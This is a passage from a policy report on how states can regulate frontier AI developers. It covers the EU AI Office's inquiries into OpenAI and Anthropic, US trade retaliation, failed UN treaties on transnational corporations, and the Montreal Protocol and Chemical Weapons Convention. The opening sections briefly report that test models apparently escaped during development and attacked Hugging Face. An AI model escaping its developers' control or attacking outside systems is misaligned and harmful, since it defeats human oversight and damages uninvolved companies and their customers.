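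KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. It also says the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the summer.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

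Opening a proceeding would not mean either company had broken the law, and a decision could take years. The EU opened proceedings against the social network X, under a different digital law, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. On a similar timetable, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come in late 2028.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly rules out the Commission's case. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it escaped during development, and said that the drafters never imagined such escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports these remarks and an anonymous Commission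 official's reply.

The official agreed that the Commission does not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected some of its customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

International law is unlikely to stop the Commission, since the EU's Court of Justice accepted the effects doctrine in the Intel case. Here the Commission could point to effects that had already happened, though it would need to show that they were substantial. It is less clear whether EU legislators used this authority when they wrote the Act.

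The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which may help the Commission because OpenAI's models attacked a real company, Hugging Face. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face, so the incident does not fit this definition well.

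The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks includes risks that arise during development. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in Europe, so they already have this duty. Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this theory, the Commission would be examining whether a company that sells models in Europe had taken the risks of its own research seriously, not regulating the test itself.

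The companies could reply that Article 55 imposes duties for each model, and that they do not yet have any for a model they have not released. But the Commission's non-binding guidelines treat later versions built on the same original training run as one model. If a model in the tests was an unreleased version of one already on sale in Europe, the Commission could say that the company's duties had begun. If it came from an entirely new training run, the Commission would find it much harder to argue that the exemption did not apply.

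Another weakness of the official's argument is that if the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, it does not cover the developer's earlier mistakes. The Commission could demand a quick report and a repair, but it would struggle to punish the poor preparation that caused the accident. Article 55 avoids this problem because its duties begin before the escape.

Both companies disclosed their incidents before the provision on fines took effect, so they could also argue that the EU may not punish conduct with a penalty that was not yet in force. The Commission might respond by looking at what they did after 2 August, such as whether they corrected their risk assessments. That would explain why it asked about this.

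If the critics are right, the EU can't supervise developers during testing, even though a model that can attack other computers may do so before anyone decides to sell it. The Commission's reading would require a developer in California to prepare its internal tests with European law in mind whenever an accident could affect people in Europe. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to the Commission's first legal battles with the companies. Only the Court of Justice can decide the matter, and only if the Commission takes a decision and a developer challenges it.

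American authorities do not have to settle whether a model was on the European market. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, formally demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If either case succeeds, an American court can enforce the result against a company based in the United States.

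### How the United States has retaliated

The US government has treated European rules on technology companies as an attack on American business and has begun to penalize the people and countries responsible for them.

Some of the consequences have fallen on individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had overseen the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against hate speech and disinformation. Breton had left office more than a year earlier, so the ban could not affect his decisions as a commissioner, but it signalled to serving officials that they might be barred too. None of the five was barred because of the AI Act.

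The same month, after the fine on X, the office of the US Trade Representative threatened to charge European service companies fees or restrict their business in the United States. It named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. If a European regulator punishes an American AI company, the United States might retaliate against a European one, which is a serious threat because Europe has so few AI companies.

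Washington has also used trade agreements to limit foreign digital taxes and regulations. Malaysia promised in October 2025 not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. South Korea promised in November 2025 that its laws on digital services, including rules for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The EU agreed in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", although the Commission said its digital laws were not part of the deal.

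These promises mostly concern taxes, network fees and platforms, but the Korean one is broad enough that American negotiators could invoke it if South Korea ordered an American developer to withdraw a model. The Korean government would then have to weigh the order against its access to the American market.

The most serious threat followed the Google fine. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". On 24 July 2026 the administration announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce and then impose tariffs or other restrictions.

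Before a Section 301 investigation can lead to tariffs, the Trade Representative must ask the foreign government for consultations, collect public comments and reach a finding, normally within twelve months. On that schedule, a decision is due by about late July 2027. The tariffs that the administration proposed in November 2026 come from a separate dispute over excess industrial capacity and are not a penalty for the Google fine or the AI Act.

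The investigation might develop like an earlier one into France's tax on digital services. The Trade Representative opened that investigation under Section 301 in July 2019 and found five months later that the tax discriminated against American companies. In July 2020 it announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, such as cosmetics and handbags, but suspended the tariff before it took effect. The United States dropped the tariff in 2021 as part of a wider agreement on taxing multinationals, under which France was to give up its tax once new international rules took effect. The threat of the tariff gave the United States something to bargain with.

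So far these measures have not visibly changed how the Commission enforces the AI Act. It sent its first requests a month after the administration announced the Section 301 investigation, then sent specific questions to two leading American developers, and is now planning formal proceedings. If the Commission had wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington, it could easily have stopped after the first requests.

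But requests for information carry little risk. The Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer or restricted a model, which are the decisions most likely to provoke retaliation. Bloomberg expects that even opening the proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. If the Commission misses January as well, it will be hard to tell whether officials are afraid of tariffs, unsure of their legal case or short of staff.

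It is also unclear whether the American government's criticism led the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, a decision that left the duties of model developers in place. European companies had criticised the rules too. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of them, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

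## Why did the United Nations fail to agree binding rules for transnational firms?

A treaty could protect countries that regulate AI developers from the kind of retaliation the EU now faces, because the developers' home states would have agreed to the rules. States have tried three times at the United Nations to agree common rules for transnational corporations (companies that control businesses in other countries). They gave up on the first two attempts, and the third has produced no treaty in twelve years.

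### The Code of Conduct

In 1972 Chile's president, Salvador Allende, complained to the UN General Assembly about the power of foreign companies. One of them, the American telephone company ITT, had been interfering in Chilean politics. Many developing countries, which had only recently become independent, shared his concern. In 1974 the UN created a Commission on Transnational Corporations, and its working group began negotiating a code of conduct in January 1977.

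Sauvant, a former UN official who worked on the talks, describes them in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* (2015). Developing countries received foreign investment but had few companies abroad, accounting for about 2% of the world's outward investment in the early 1980s. They wanted a code under which companies would obey local laws, stay out of politics and disclose more about their business. Western countries, where most of the companies had their headquarters, cared more about how host governments treated those companies, because nationalisations had peaked in the early 1970s. The Soviet bloc sided with the developing countries but wanted to exempt its own state-owned firms.

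The two main groups could have made a deal that included rules for both companies and governments, and for a few years this seemed to work. Sten Niklasson, the Swedish chair of the working group, told Sauvant that he invited key delegates to a remote castle in Sweden and locked everyone up until they compromised. By 1982 negotiators had fully agreed two thirds of the code's 71 provisions.

The provisions on how governments should treat companies were much harder to agree on. If a government nationalised a foreign-owned copper mine, for example, Western countries wanted international law to guarantee the owner "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation and the right to take the dispute to international arbitrators. Latin American governments replied that a foreign company should be treated the same as a local one, under national law and in national courts.

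Negotiators also disagreed about whether the code should be binding. Developing countries wanted binding rules for companies but not for themselves, with strong enforcement against companies and weak enforcement against governments. Western countries favoured the opposite approach to enforcement. Negotiators postponed the decision by putting both "should" and "shall" in brackets in the draft, although most delegates privately expected a voluntary code. Even a voluntary code worried Western governments, which feared that a UN committee set up to discuss it would become a tribunal for their companies. So the UN probably failed to agree even a voluntary code.

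### When host countries began to compete

While the talks dragged on, developing countries became more welcoming to foreign companies. A debt crisis began in Mexico in 1982 and spread, and governments that could no longer borrow wanted foreign companies to build factories instead. They set up agencies to attract investors. According to Sauvant, about 95% of the 1,641 changes to countries' investment rules in the 1990s were meant to welcome foreign companies.

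Western governments, meanwhile, found another way to protect their investors, by signing treaties with one developing country at a time. These treaties required the host government to treat investors fairly and usually let investors take it to arbitration. About 130 of these bilateral investment treaties existed in 1980, and more than 1,800 by the end of the 1990s. They gave Western countries a binding version of the half of the code they wanted, and generally imposed no duties on companies. The elections of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had also brought in governments that disliked regulating business at all.

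In May 1990 the Mexican chair, Miguel Marin-Bosch, made a last attempt at agreement. He asked Western delegates what wording they could accept on the unresolved points, and put their suggestions, especially the British and American ones, into his own draft. The United States and Britain still rejected it. In March 1991 the American government told its embassies to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations" and to approach officials responsible for investment, not those who dealt with the UN. By July 1992 neither side wanted to continue, and the UN formally ended the talks the next year. Sauvant thinks that if there was ever a real chance of agreement, it had passed by about 1982.

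Staggs Kelsall, in *‘Poisonous Flowers on the Dust-heap of a Dying Capitalism’*, gives more weight to a dispute about international law. Western governments argued that custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do, already protected foreign investors. Developing countries had played little part in making that law, and they hoped the code would gradually help create new custom closer to their own practice. On this reading, they wanted international rules for companies that each government could apply in line with its own development plans, rather than a binding treaty.

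In 1984 Sidney Dell, who ran the UN's centre on transnational corporations, reported to the secretary-general that all sides wanted language vague enough for each to interpret in its own way. They tried many drafts but could not find such language. Staggs Kelsall regards this as a kind of success, because states refused to give up their principles to agree on a text.

The dispute over custom helps to explain the deadlock of the mid-1980s, but it explains less about why the talks finally failed. Marin-Bosch's draft adopted Western language on the main unresolved points, and the United States and Britain still refused it. It is also hard to call the outcome a success for developing countries, because many of them soon accepted the protections they had resisted in the code through a series of investment treaties.

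The two accounts also help to answer the lawyer Jonathan Charney, who argued in 1983 that drafters were taking a risk by not giving companies a larger role. Staggs Kelsall points out that business groups, including the International Chamber of Commerce, gave their views throughout the talks and pressed for a voluntary code. With a larger role, companies would probably have asked for the same thing.

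### The 2003 Norms

The UN's Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a group of independent experts, started the second attempt without instructions from governments. On 13 August 2003 it unanimously adopted a set of "Norms" for companies. Oxford Analytica's *Human rights norms good for business* describes them as the first comprehensive international human rights norms written specifically for business.

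Human rights treaties bind states, but the Norms would have placed duties on companies directly. A mining company would have had to protect its workers' rights even where the local government did not, accept monitoring by the UN, and compensate people it harmed. This would have helped most in countries with weak or corrupt governments. But the Norms limited these duties to companies' "spheres of activity and influence". This phrase left it unclear where a company's duty ended and the government's began, so the two could blame each other if, for example, a mining town had no clinic.

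Amnesty International's *Report of the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights* (2004) carried a statement of support for the Norms from 194 civil society organisations. The main business lobbies opposed them. In a joint paper, the International Organisation of Employers and the International Chamber of Commerce argued that the Norms would undermine progress already being made on human rights.

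The governments on the Commission on Human Rights, the Sub-Commission's parent body, declined to adopt the text in April 2004. ECOSOC's *Decision 2004/279* (2004), which endorsed the Commission's position, says that the Commission had not requested the Norms and that "as a draft proposal" they had no legal standing. The decision also told the experts not to monitor companies under the Norms.

The words "as a draft proposal" were a small concession to supporters. In an earlier version, the UN Commission on Human Rights (2004) had said simply that the document had no legal standing, which might have counted against any later text based on it. Amnesty International welcomed the decision because governments had also asked for a report on how to strengthen standards for companies.

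The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner on Human Rights* (2005) suggested that governments look further at what direct legal duties for companies would mean and who would monitor them. The Commission voted in 2005 to ask the secretary-general for a special representative on the subject instead of adopting the Norms, which went no further. According to Kinley and Chambers, in *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations*, forty-nine members voted in favour, and the United States, Australia and South Africa voted against.

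### The treaty under negotiation since 2014

Ecuador and South Africa reopened the question at the Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission. On 26 June 2014 the Council set up a working group to draft a binding treaty, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions (UN Human Rights Council, *Elaboration of an international legally binding instrument on transnational corporations*, 2014). Fewer than half of the Council's 47 members voted for the proposal.

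China, India, Russia and South Africa voted in favour. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea voted against, and Brazil, Mexico and Saudi Arabia abstained. China said its support depended on detailed studies and a gradual process. The United States and the EU said they would not take part in the talks.

John Ruggie, the Harvard political scientist appointed special representative in 2005, spent six years writing voluntary principles on business and human rights. In *The Past as Prologue*, he objected mainly to the scope of the new treaty, which would have to deal with labour, privacy, the environment, corruption and several other areas of law. He argued that any text covering them all would be too abstract to help victims.

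The planned treaty was also too narrow in one respect, because a footnote in the resolution excluded local companies. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh housed local factories that supplied foreign brands. Its collapse in 2013 killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Ruggie pointed out that the treaty would have covered the brands but not the factory owners.

Ruggie predicted that if Ecuador and its allies did not change course, the talks would either drag on for a decade or more, or produce a treaty that most transnational companies' home countries did not ratify. He preferred narrow treaties, beginning with companies' involvement in the worst abuses, such as slavery and genocide.

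Ruggie was partly defending his own voluntary principles, but he criticised the treaty's opponents too. Britain and the International Chamber of Commerce had stressed that national law should come first. Ruggie asked why, if national courts were good enough, companies needed some 3,000 investment agreements that let them take governments to international arbitration.

Supporters of the treaty reply that voluntary rules leave out the part that costs companies money. In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for a binding instrument and cited figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026) reports the figures: about 70% of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct, but only 10% commit to offering remedies for the harm they cause. This is a good argument that victims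 need more than promises, but it does not address Ruggie's point about home countries. His prediction of a long delay has also come true.

The text has changed a lot since 2014. The chair's July 2023 draft covers local companies as well as transnational ones. It also avoids the main legal difficulty of the Norms by placing the duties on states, which would have to hold companies liable for harm and make them check their operations for human rights risks. Negotiators have been revising it since. In May 2026, they were still working on the preamble and definitions at a consultation that 35 states attended, according to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations*.

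CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), by an alliance of Catholic development organisations, reported that 63 states attended the October 2025 session and described a significant political advance. But according to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, states at the October 2026 session agreed only on a new timetable, with the next draft due in February 2027. The United States has left the talks. The EU attends and makes statements but does not formally negotiate.

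The states still taking part disagree about basic points. South Africa, China, Cuba, Pakistan and the Gulf states want the treaty to cover only transnational companies, while the EU, Britain and Brazil want it to cover every company. South Africa's position reflects its experience with foreign mining companies. China and the Gulf states, taz reports, want to protect their own state-owned firms, much as the Soviet bloc did in the 1970s. Delegates also argued about whether victims could sue in the country where a company has its headquarters, and whether the treaty should give way to investment agreements when the two conflict.

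### What governments adopted instead

Meanwhile, governments agreed on several voluntary texts. The OECD adopted its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976, after less than eighteen months of negotiation. Its members already had similar laws, and trade unions were pressing them to act. One union official called the Guidelines a "pre-emptive strike" against the UN code. According to Sauvant, they also showed developing countries how far the West would go in the UN talks.

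Companies do not have to follow the Guidelines, but the governments that adopt them must run national contact points, offices that try to settle complaints. From 2000 to 2013 these offices received around 300 complaints, almost all from unions and campaign groups. A contact point cannot punish a company, but the right to complain kept the Guidelines in use, and governments have expanded them several times. The UN's 1980 principles on competition, which let only governments raise issues, did not lead to a comparable number of cases.

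Ruggie's Guiding Principles also passed easily, with unanimous endorsement from the Human Rights Council in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights and check their own operations for risks, and victims need a remedy. They create no new legal duties, but some governments have turned parts of them into law. Germany passed a law on supply chains in 2021, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024. According to taz, nine more countries, including Brazil, India and South Korea, have begun work on such laws since the start of 2025.

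The World Health Organization's 1981 code on breast-milk substitutes had the most influence on national law. Campaigners had blamed Nestlé and other companies for marketing infant formula in places where mothers had to mix it with dirty water. The code calls on governments to ban companies from advertising formula to the public and giving mothers free samples. Delegates adopted it by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against.

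The code was a recommendation, so it needed no ratification, and each government could apply it without help from Switzerland or the United States. By 2022, 144 of the WHO's 194 member states had put at least some of it into law, but only 32 had laws that closely matched it, according to a count by the WHO, UNICEF and a network of campaign groups.

The breast-milk code is an encouraging precedent for some AI rules. Kenya's health ministry can see a formula advertisement on a Nairobi billboard and fine the local distributor. It could similarly enforce a shared standard on how chatbots talk to children by testing the product Kenyans use. But it could not check how a company in California protects a model from theft during training, so enforcing a recommendation on that would still depend on the American government.

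### Would an AI treaty fail for the same reasons?

Opposition from home states is the cause most likely to recur. The American government helped to end the UN code, voted against starting talks on the present treaty and has now left them. An AI treaty without the United States could repeat the second outcome Ruggie feared, in which many countries ratify but the rules never apply to most of the companies they were meant for. China's vote in 2014 suggests that it might join negotiations but try to exempt companies it considers important.

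The American government may also have less need for an AI treaty because it can get what it wants from one country at a time. South Korea's promise about its digital rules, like the investment treaties of the 1980s and 1990s, protects the home state's companies without imposing any duties on them.

Market states may also weaken their own position. Developing countries lost interest in the UN code when they needed foreign factories, and a government that hopes for a new data centre or early access to a model has a similar reason not to insist on strict rules.

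Negotiators have more control over the treaty's scope. The UN code tried to regulate tax, technology transfer, consumer protection and the nationalisation of mines in one document. An AI treaty could require one thing, such as an independent test of the most capable models before release. Such a narrow treaty would be easier to draft and to check, although governments might add copyright, jobs and disinformation until it was as broad as the UN code. It could also avoid the legal problem with the Norms by placing the duties on states rather than firms.

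Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to regulate. Sauvant puts the number of multinational enterprises at more than 100,000, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Inspectors could realistically visit all of them. The drawback of having so few is that a government that sees a handful of companies as essential to its economic and military strength will probably defend each of them harder than it would defend an average mining firm.

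A more important difference is who suffers the harm. When ITT interfered in Chile, Americans were in little danger, and Western governments could handle misconduct at home in their own courts. A powerful AI model could injure people in its own country first. The American government can regulate its own developers by statute, but it would need a treaty to restrain Chinese ones, and China would need one to restrain American ones. The two could therefore trade limits. No such bargain was available in the 1970s, when nearly all the companies were based in one group of countries and another group hosted them.

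The International Chamber of Commerce favoured international guidelines in the 1970s, provided they were voluntary. Some AI developers have likewise asked for regulation, but their support would make a treaty more likely only if it continued once the text included inspections and penalties.

Finally, political interest can fade before negotiations end. The OECD finished its Guidelines while unions were pressing for action, but the UN negotiators did not finish in the roughly six years before conditions became unfavourable. The AI incidents of July 2026 have put developers under similar pressure, but the next generation of models will probably arrive long before a UN working group could agree on definitions.

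## Which treaties have changed what firms do, and why?

Treaties can change an industry, even though the UN failed to agree on rules for all transnational companies. Under the Montreal Protocol, companies stopped making nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened private chemical plants to international inspectors. But most treaties have had little measurable effect.

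### What the average treaty achieves

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined the existing statistical research on whether treaties work. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail for their results to be pooled, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus.

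Researchers found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their members intended, but they found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments gained credit for signing and faced no penalty for ignoring it.

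In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman compare four ways of holding members to their promises: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules and enforcement, meaning penalties for governments such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it.

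The review also found that treaties negotiated by a few countries did better than those negotiated by many, possibly because each additional government wants the text weakened in a different place. Effects were larger when measured at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour through public attention and contact between officials.

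These averages have three limitations. To compare studies of very different subjects, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, so a small effect in a large study can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Some treaties may also look ineffective because nobody has studied them well. Finally, governments choose which treaties to enforce, so enforcement will look more useful than it is if they accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, and less useful if they save penalties for the hardest promises.

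### Easy promises are easy to keep

States can comply almost perfectly with a treaty that changes almost nothing. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made this argument against scholars who had noticed that states usually obey treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Those scholars concluded that treaties need better management, such as technical help and clearer rules, more than they need penalties.

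Downs and his co-authors compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to break. The researchers therefore judge a treaty by its "depth", meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

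The paper uses a simple model to show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. Either can gain by secretly keeping its tariff high, and the other can respond by suspending the deal. The countries value each period's benefits at 95% of the previous period's, so a cheat punished for two periods loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times what the treaty is worth to it per period. In this model, that is enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5%. Under permanent punishment, the cheat loses 19 times the treaty's value per period, but this still doesn't deter cheating on cuts of more than about 37%.

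In trade law, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement. Under the earlier global trade agreement, GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the decision, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed the veto. Arms control is a partial exception. The treaties that reduced missiles and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War required deep cuts but had no formal penalties. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to know how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties.

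A treaty that only required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks would be shallow, because several already publish them. A treaty that required developers to delay a model for six months when it failed a test would be much deeper, and a developer would have far more to gain by breaking it.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. These gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

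A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to be able to sell replacements. The Montreal Protocol was therefore partly in DuPont's interest, since it raised demand for the replacements and bound DuPont's competitors too. In March 1988, before the protocol had entered into force, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

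The protocol also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. Article 4, as currently published in the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Article 4*, bans members from exporting controlled chemicals to non-members or importing them from non-members. It also provides for import bans on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The 1987 version, also published by UNEP, imposed an export ban only on developing-country members.

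These trade rules do more than punish countries for refusing to sign. A non-member can keep trading if the members find that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and has reported its data. A country that has joined the protocol but rejects the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so governments have a reason to accept each new round of controls. In line with this, *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries opening up to trade tended to ratify the protocol's amendments faster, though this association doesn't prove that the trade rules were the reason.

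Poorer countries needed help as well as pressure. The treaty gave them ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 its members created a fund, financed by industrialised countries, to cover the cost of converting factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for chemicals already under control without a new round of ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised members. The change binds every member six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Members used both routes quickly. By 1992 they had replaced the original target of a 50% cut with an end to CFC production in industrialised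 countries by 1996, apart from a few essential uses.

World consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. Countries have now phased out 98% of all ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

The protocol reached DuPont through national law. Congress passed a law in 1990 under which the Environmental Protection Agency gave each producer a shrinking allowance, and companies that exceeded theirs faced penalties. Congress also taxed CFCs, which made the replacements more competitive. When criminals began smuggling cheap CFCs into the country for old car air conditioners, American customs officers and prosecutors pursued them. Members of the protocol later added a requirement to license imports and exports, and the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the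 ozone layer* describes how trade in these chemicals now runs through such licences.

The most serious known violation of the Montreal Protocol came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists found that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced about half of the rise to eastern China, where foam manufacturers were using illegally produced CFC-11. The protocol has no inspectors who could enter a factory in Shandong, so only the Chinese state could stop the violation. Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

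It is unclear how much of the overall success is due to the treaty. Downs and colleagues call it shallow. They cite 1994 research arguing that the protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and they add that most of the early reductions came before ratification.

That criticism is fair for the first few years but weaker for later ones. Studies from 1994 could not cover the later factory closures in China and India that the fund paid for. The timing of the early cuts is also ambiguous, because a company that expects binding limits may act before they apply. DuPont made its announcement six months after governments signed the protocol, but new scientific evidence of ozone loss had also appeared in the month of the announcement. The treaty probably did less than its admirers believe to start the decline in industrialised countries, and more to spread it to other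 countries.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons are a harder problem because some of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members, therefore bans the weapons and also requires monitoring of the civilian industry that could make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, conducts the inspections.

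Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws that make its prohibitions binding on people and companies. By early 2026, 131 members had reported laws covering all the basic measures, 36 had reported partial laws, and 26 had reported none or sent no information, according to OPCW (2026). Almost a third of members therefore had still not reported complete laws nearly three decades after the convention took effect.

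In Britain, which has such laws, a company that makes or uses certain chemicals must send data to the government, which combines them with data from universities and public bodies and reports to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* sets out the timetable. Britain must report past activity within 90 days of the end of the year and planned activity 60 or 90 days before the year begins, depending on the chemical. A company that hides its production breaks British law, and British prosecutors handle the case.

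International inspectors visit a sample of plants to check the declarations. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. The rules on trade with non-members depend on how dangerous a chemical is.

| Type of plant | Example of what it handles | Inspections in 2025 | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
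| Schedule 1 | Sarin, for research or protective purposes | 11 | None allowed |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and some inks | 49 | None since 2000, apart from some weak mixtures |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 10 | Exports need a guarantee of peaceful use |
| Other chemical production | Organic chemicals outside the three lists | 130 | No special limits |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned that travel costs and security problems might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. Thousands of plants fall into the category of "other chemical production facilities", so most of them go many years without an inspection.

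Money also limits the OPCW. Late payments by members forced it to use up its entire cash reserve in October 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their recipes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a company and its government negotiate what inspectors see in sensitive areas, for instance by covering unrelated equipment. OPCW staff must keep what they learn confidential, and a commission handles disputes over leaks. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes these rules as essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

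The convention's trade limits helped persuade the United States to join. The main American chemical industry association supported the convention and warned that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved ratification in April 1997, five days before the convention took effect. Many senators voted yes for security reasons, so the trade limits only partly explain the vote. But this is a rare case of companies asking their own government to accept international inspections of their plants.

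American lawmakers then weakened the convention's inspections when they passed the law that put it into effect. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A government can ratify a treaty and still limit its effect on companies at home.

The convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and the accused government must give inspectors some access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing and that the other side would retaliate by demanding one too.

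### What happened in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. The government of Bashar al-Assad declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, and other countries helped remove and destroy it.

Syria's declaration to the OPCW was false. OPCW staff later identified 26 problems with it, such as large quantities of chemical agents that Syria could not account for, and had resolved only seven by March 2026. Four OPCW reports attributed chemical attacks to Syria's armed forces, including some carried out after Syria had joined the convention. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the team that identifies attackers could not enter the country while Assad was in power.

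The inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons with the new government's help, and in August they confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). By October members had restored Syria's rights, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Even a cooperative government could not guarantee good access. In January 2026 inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders and learned that someone had taken them to a scrapyard the month before.

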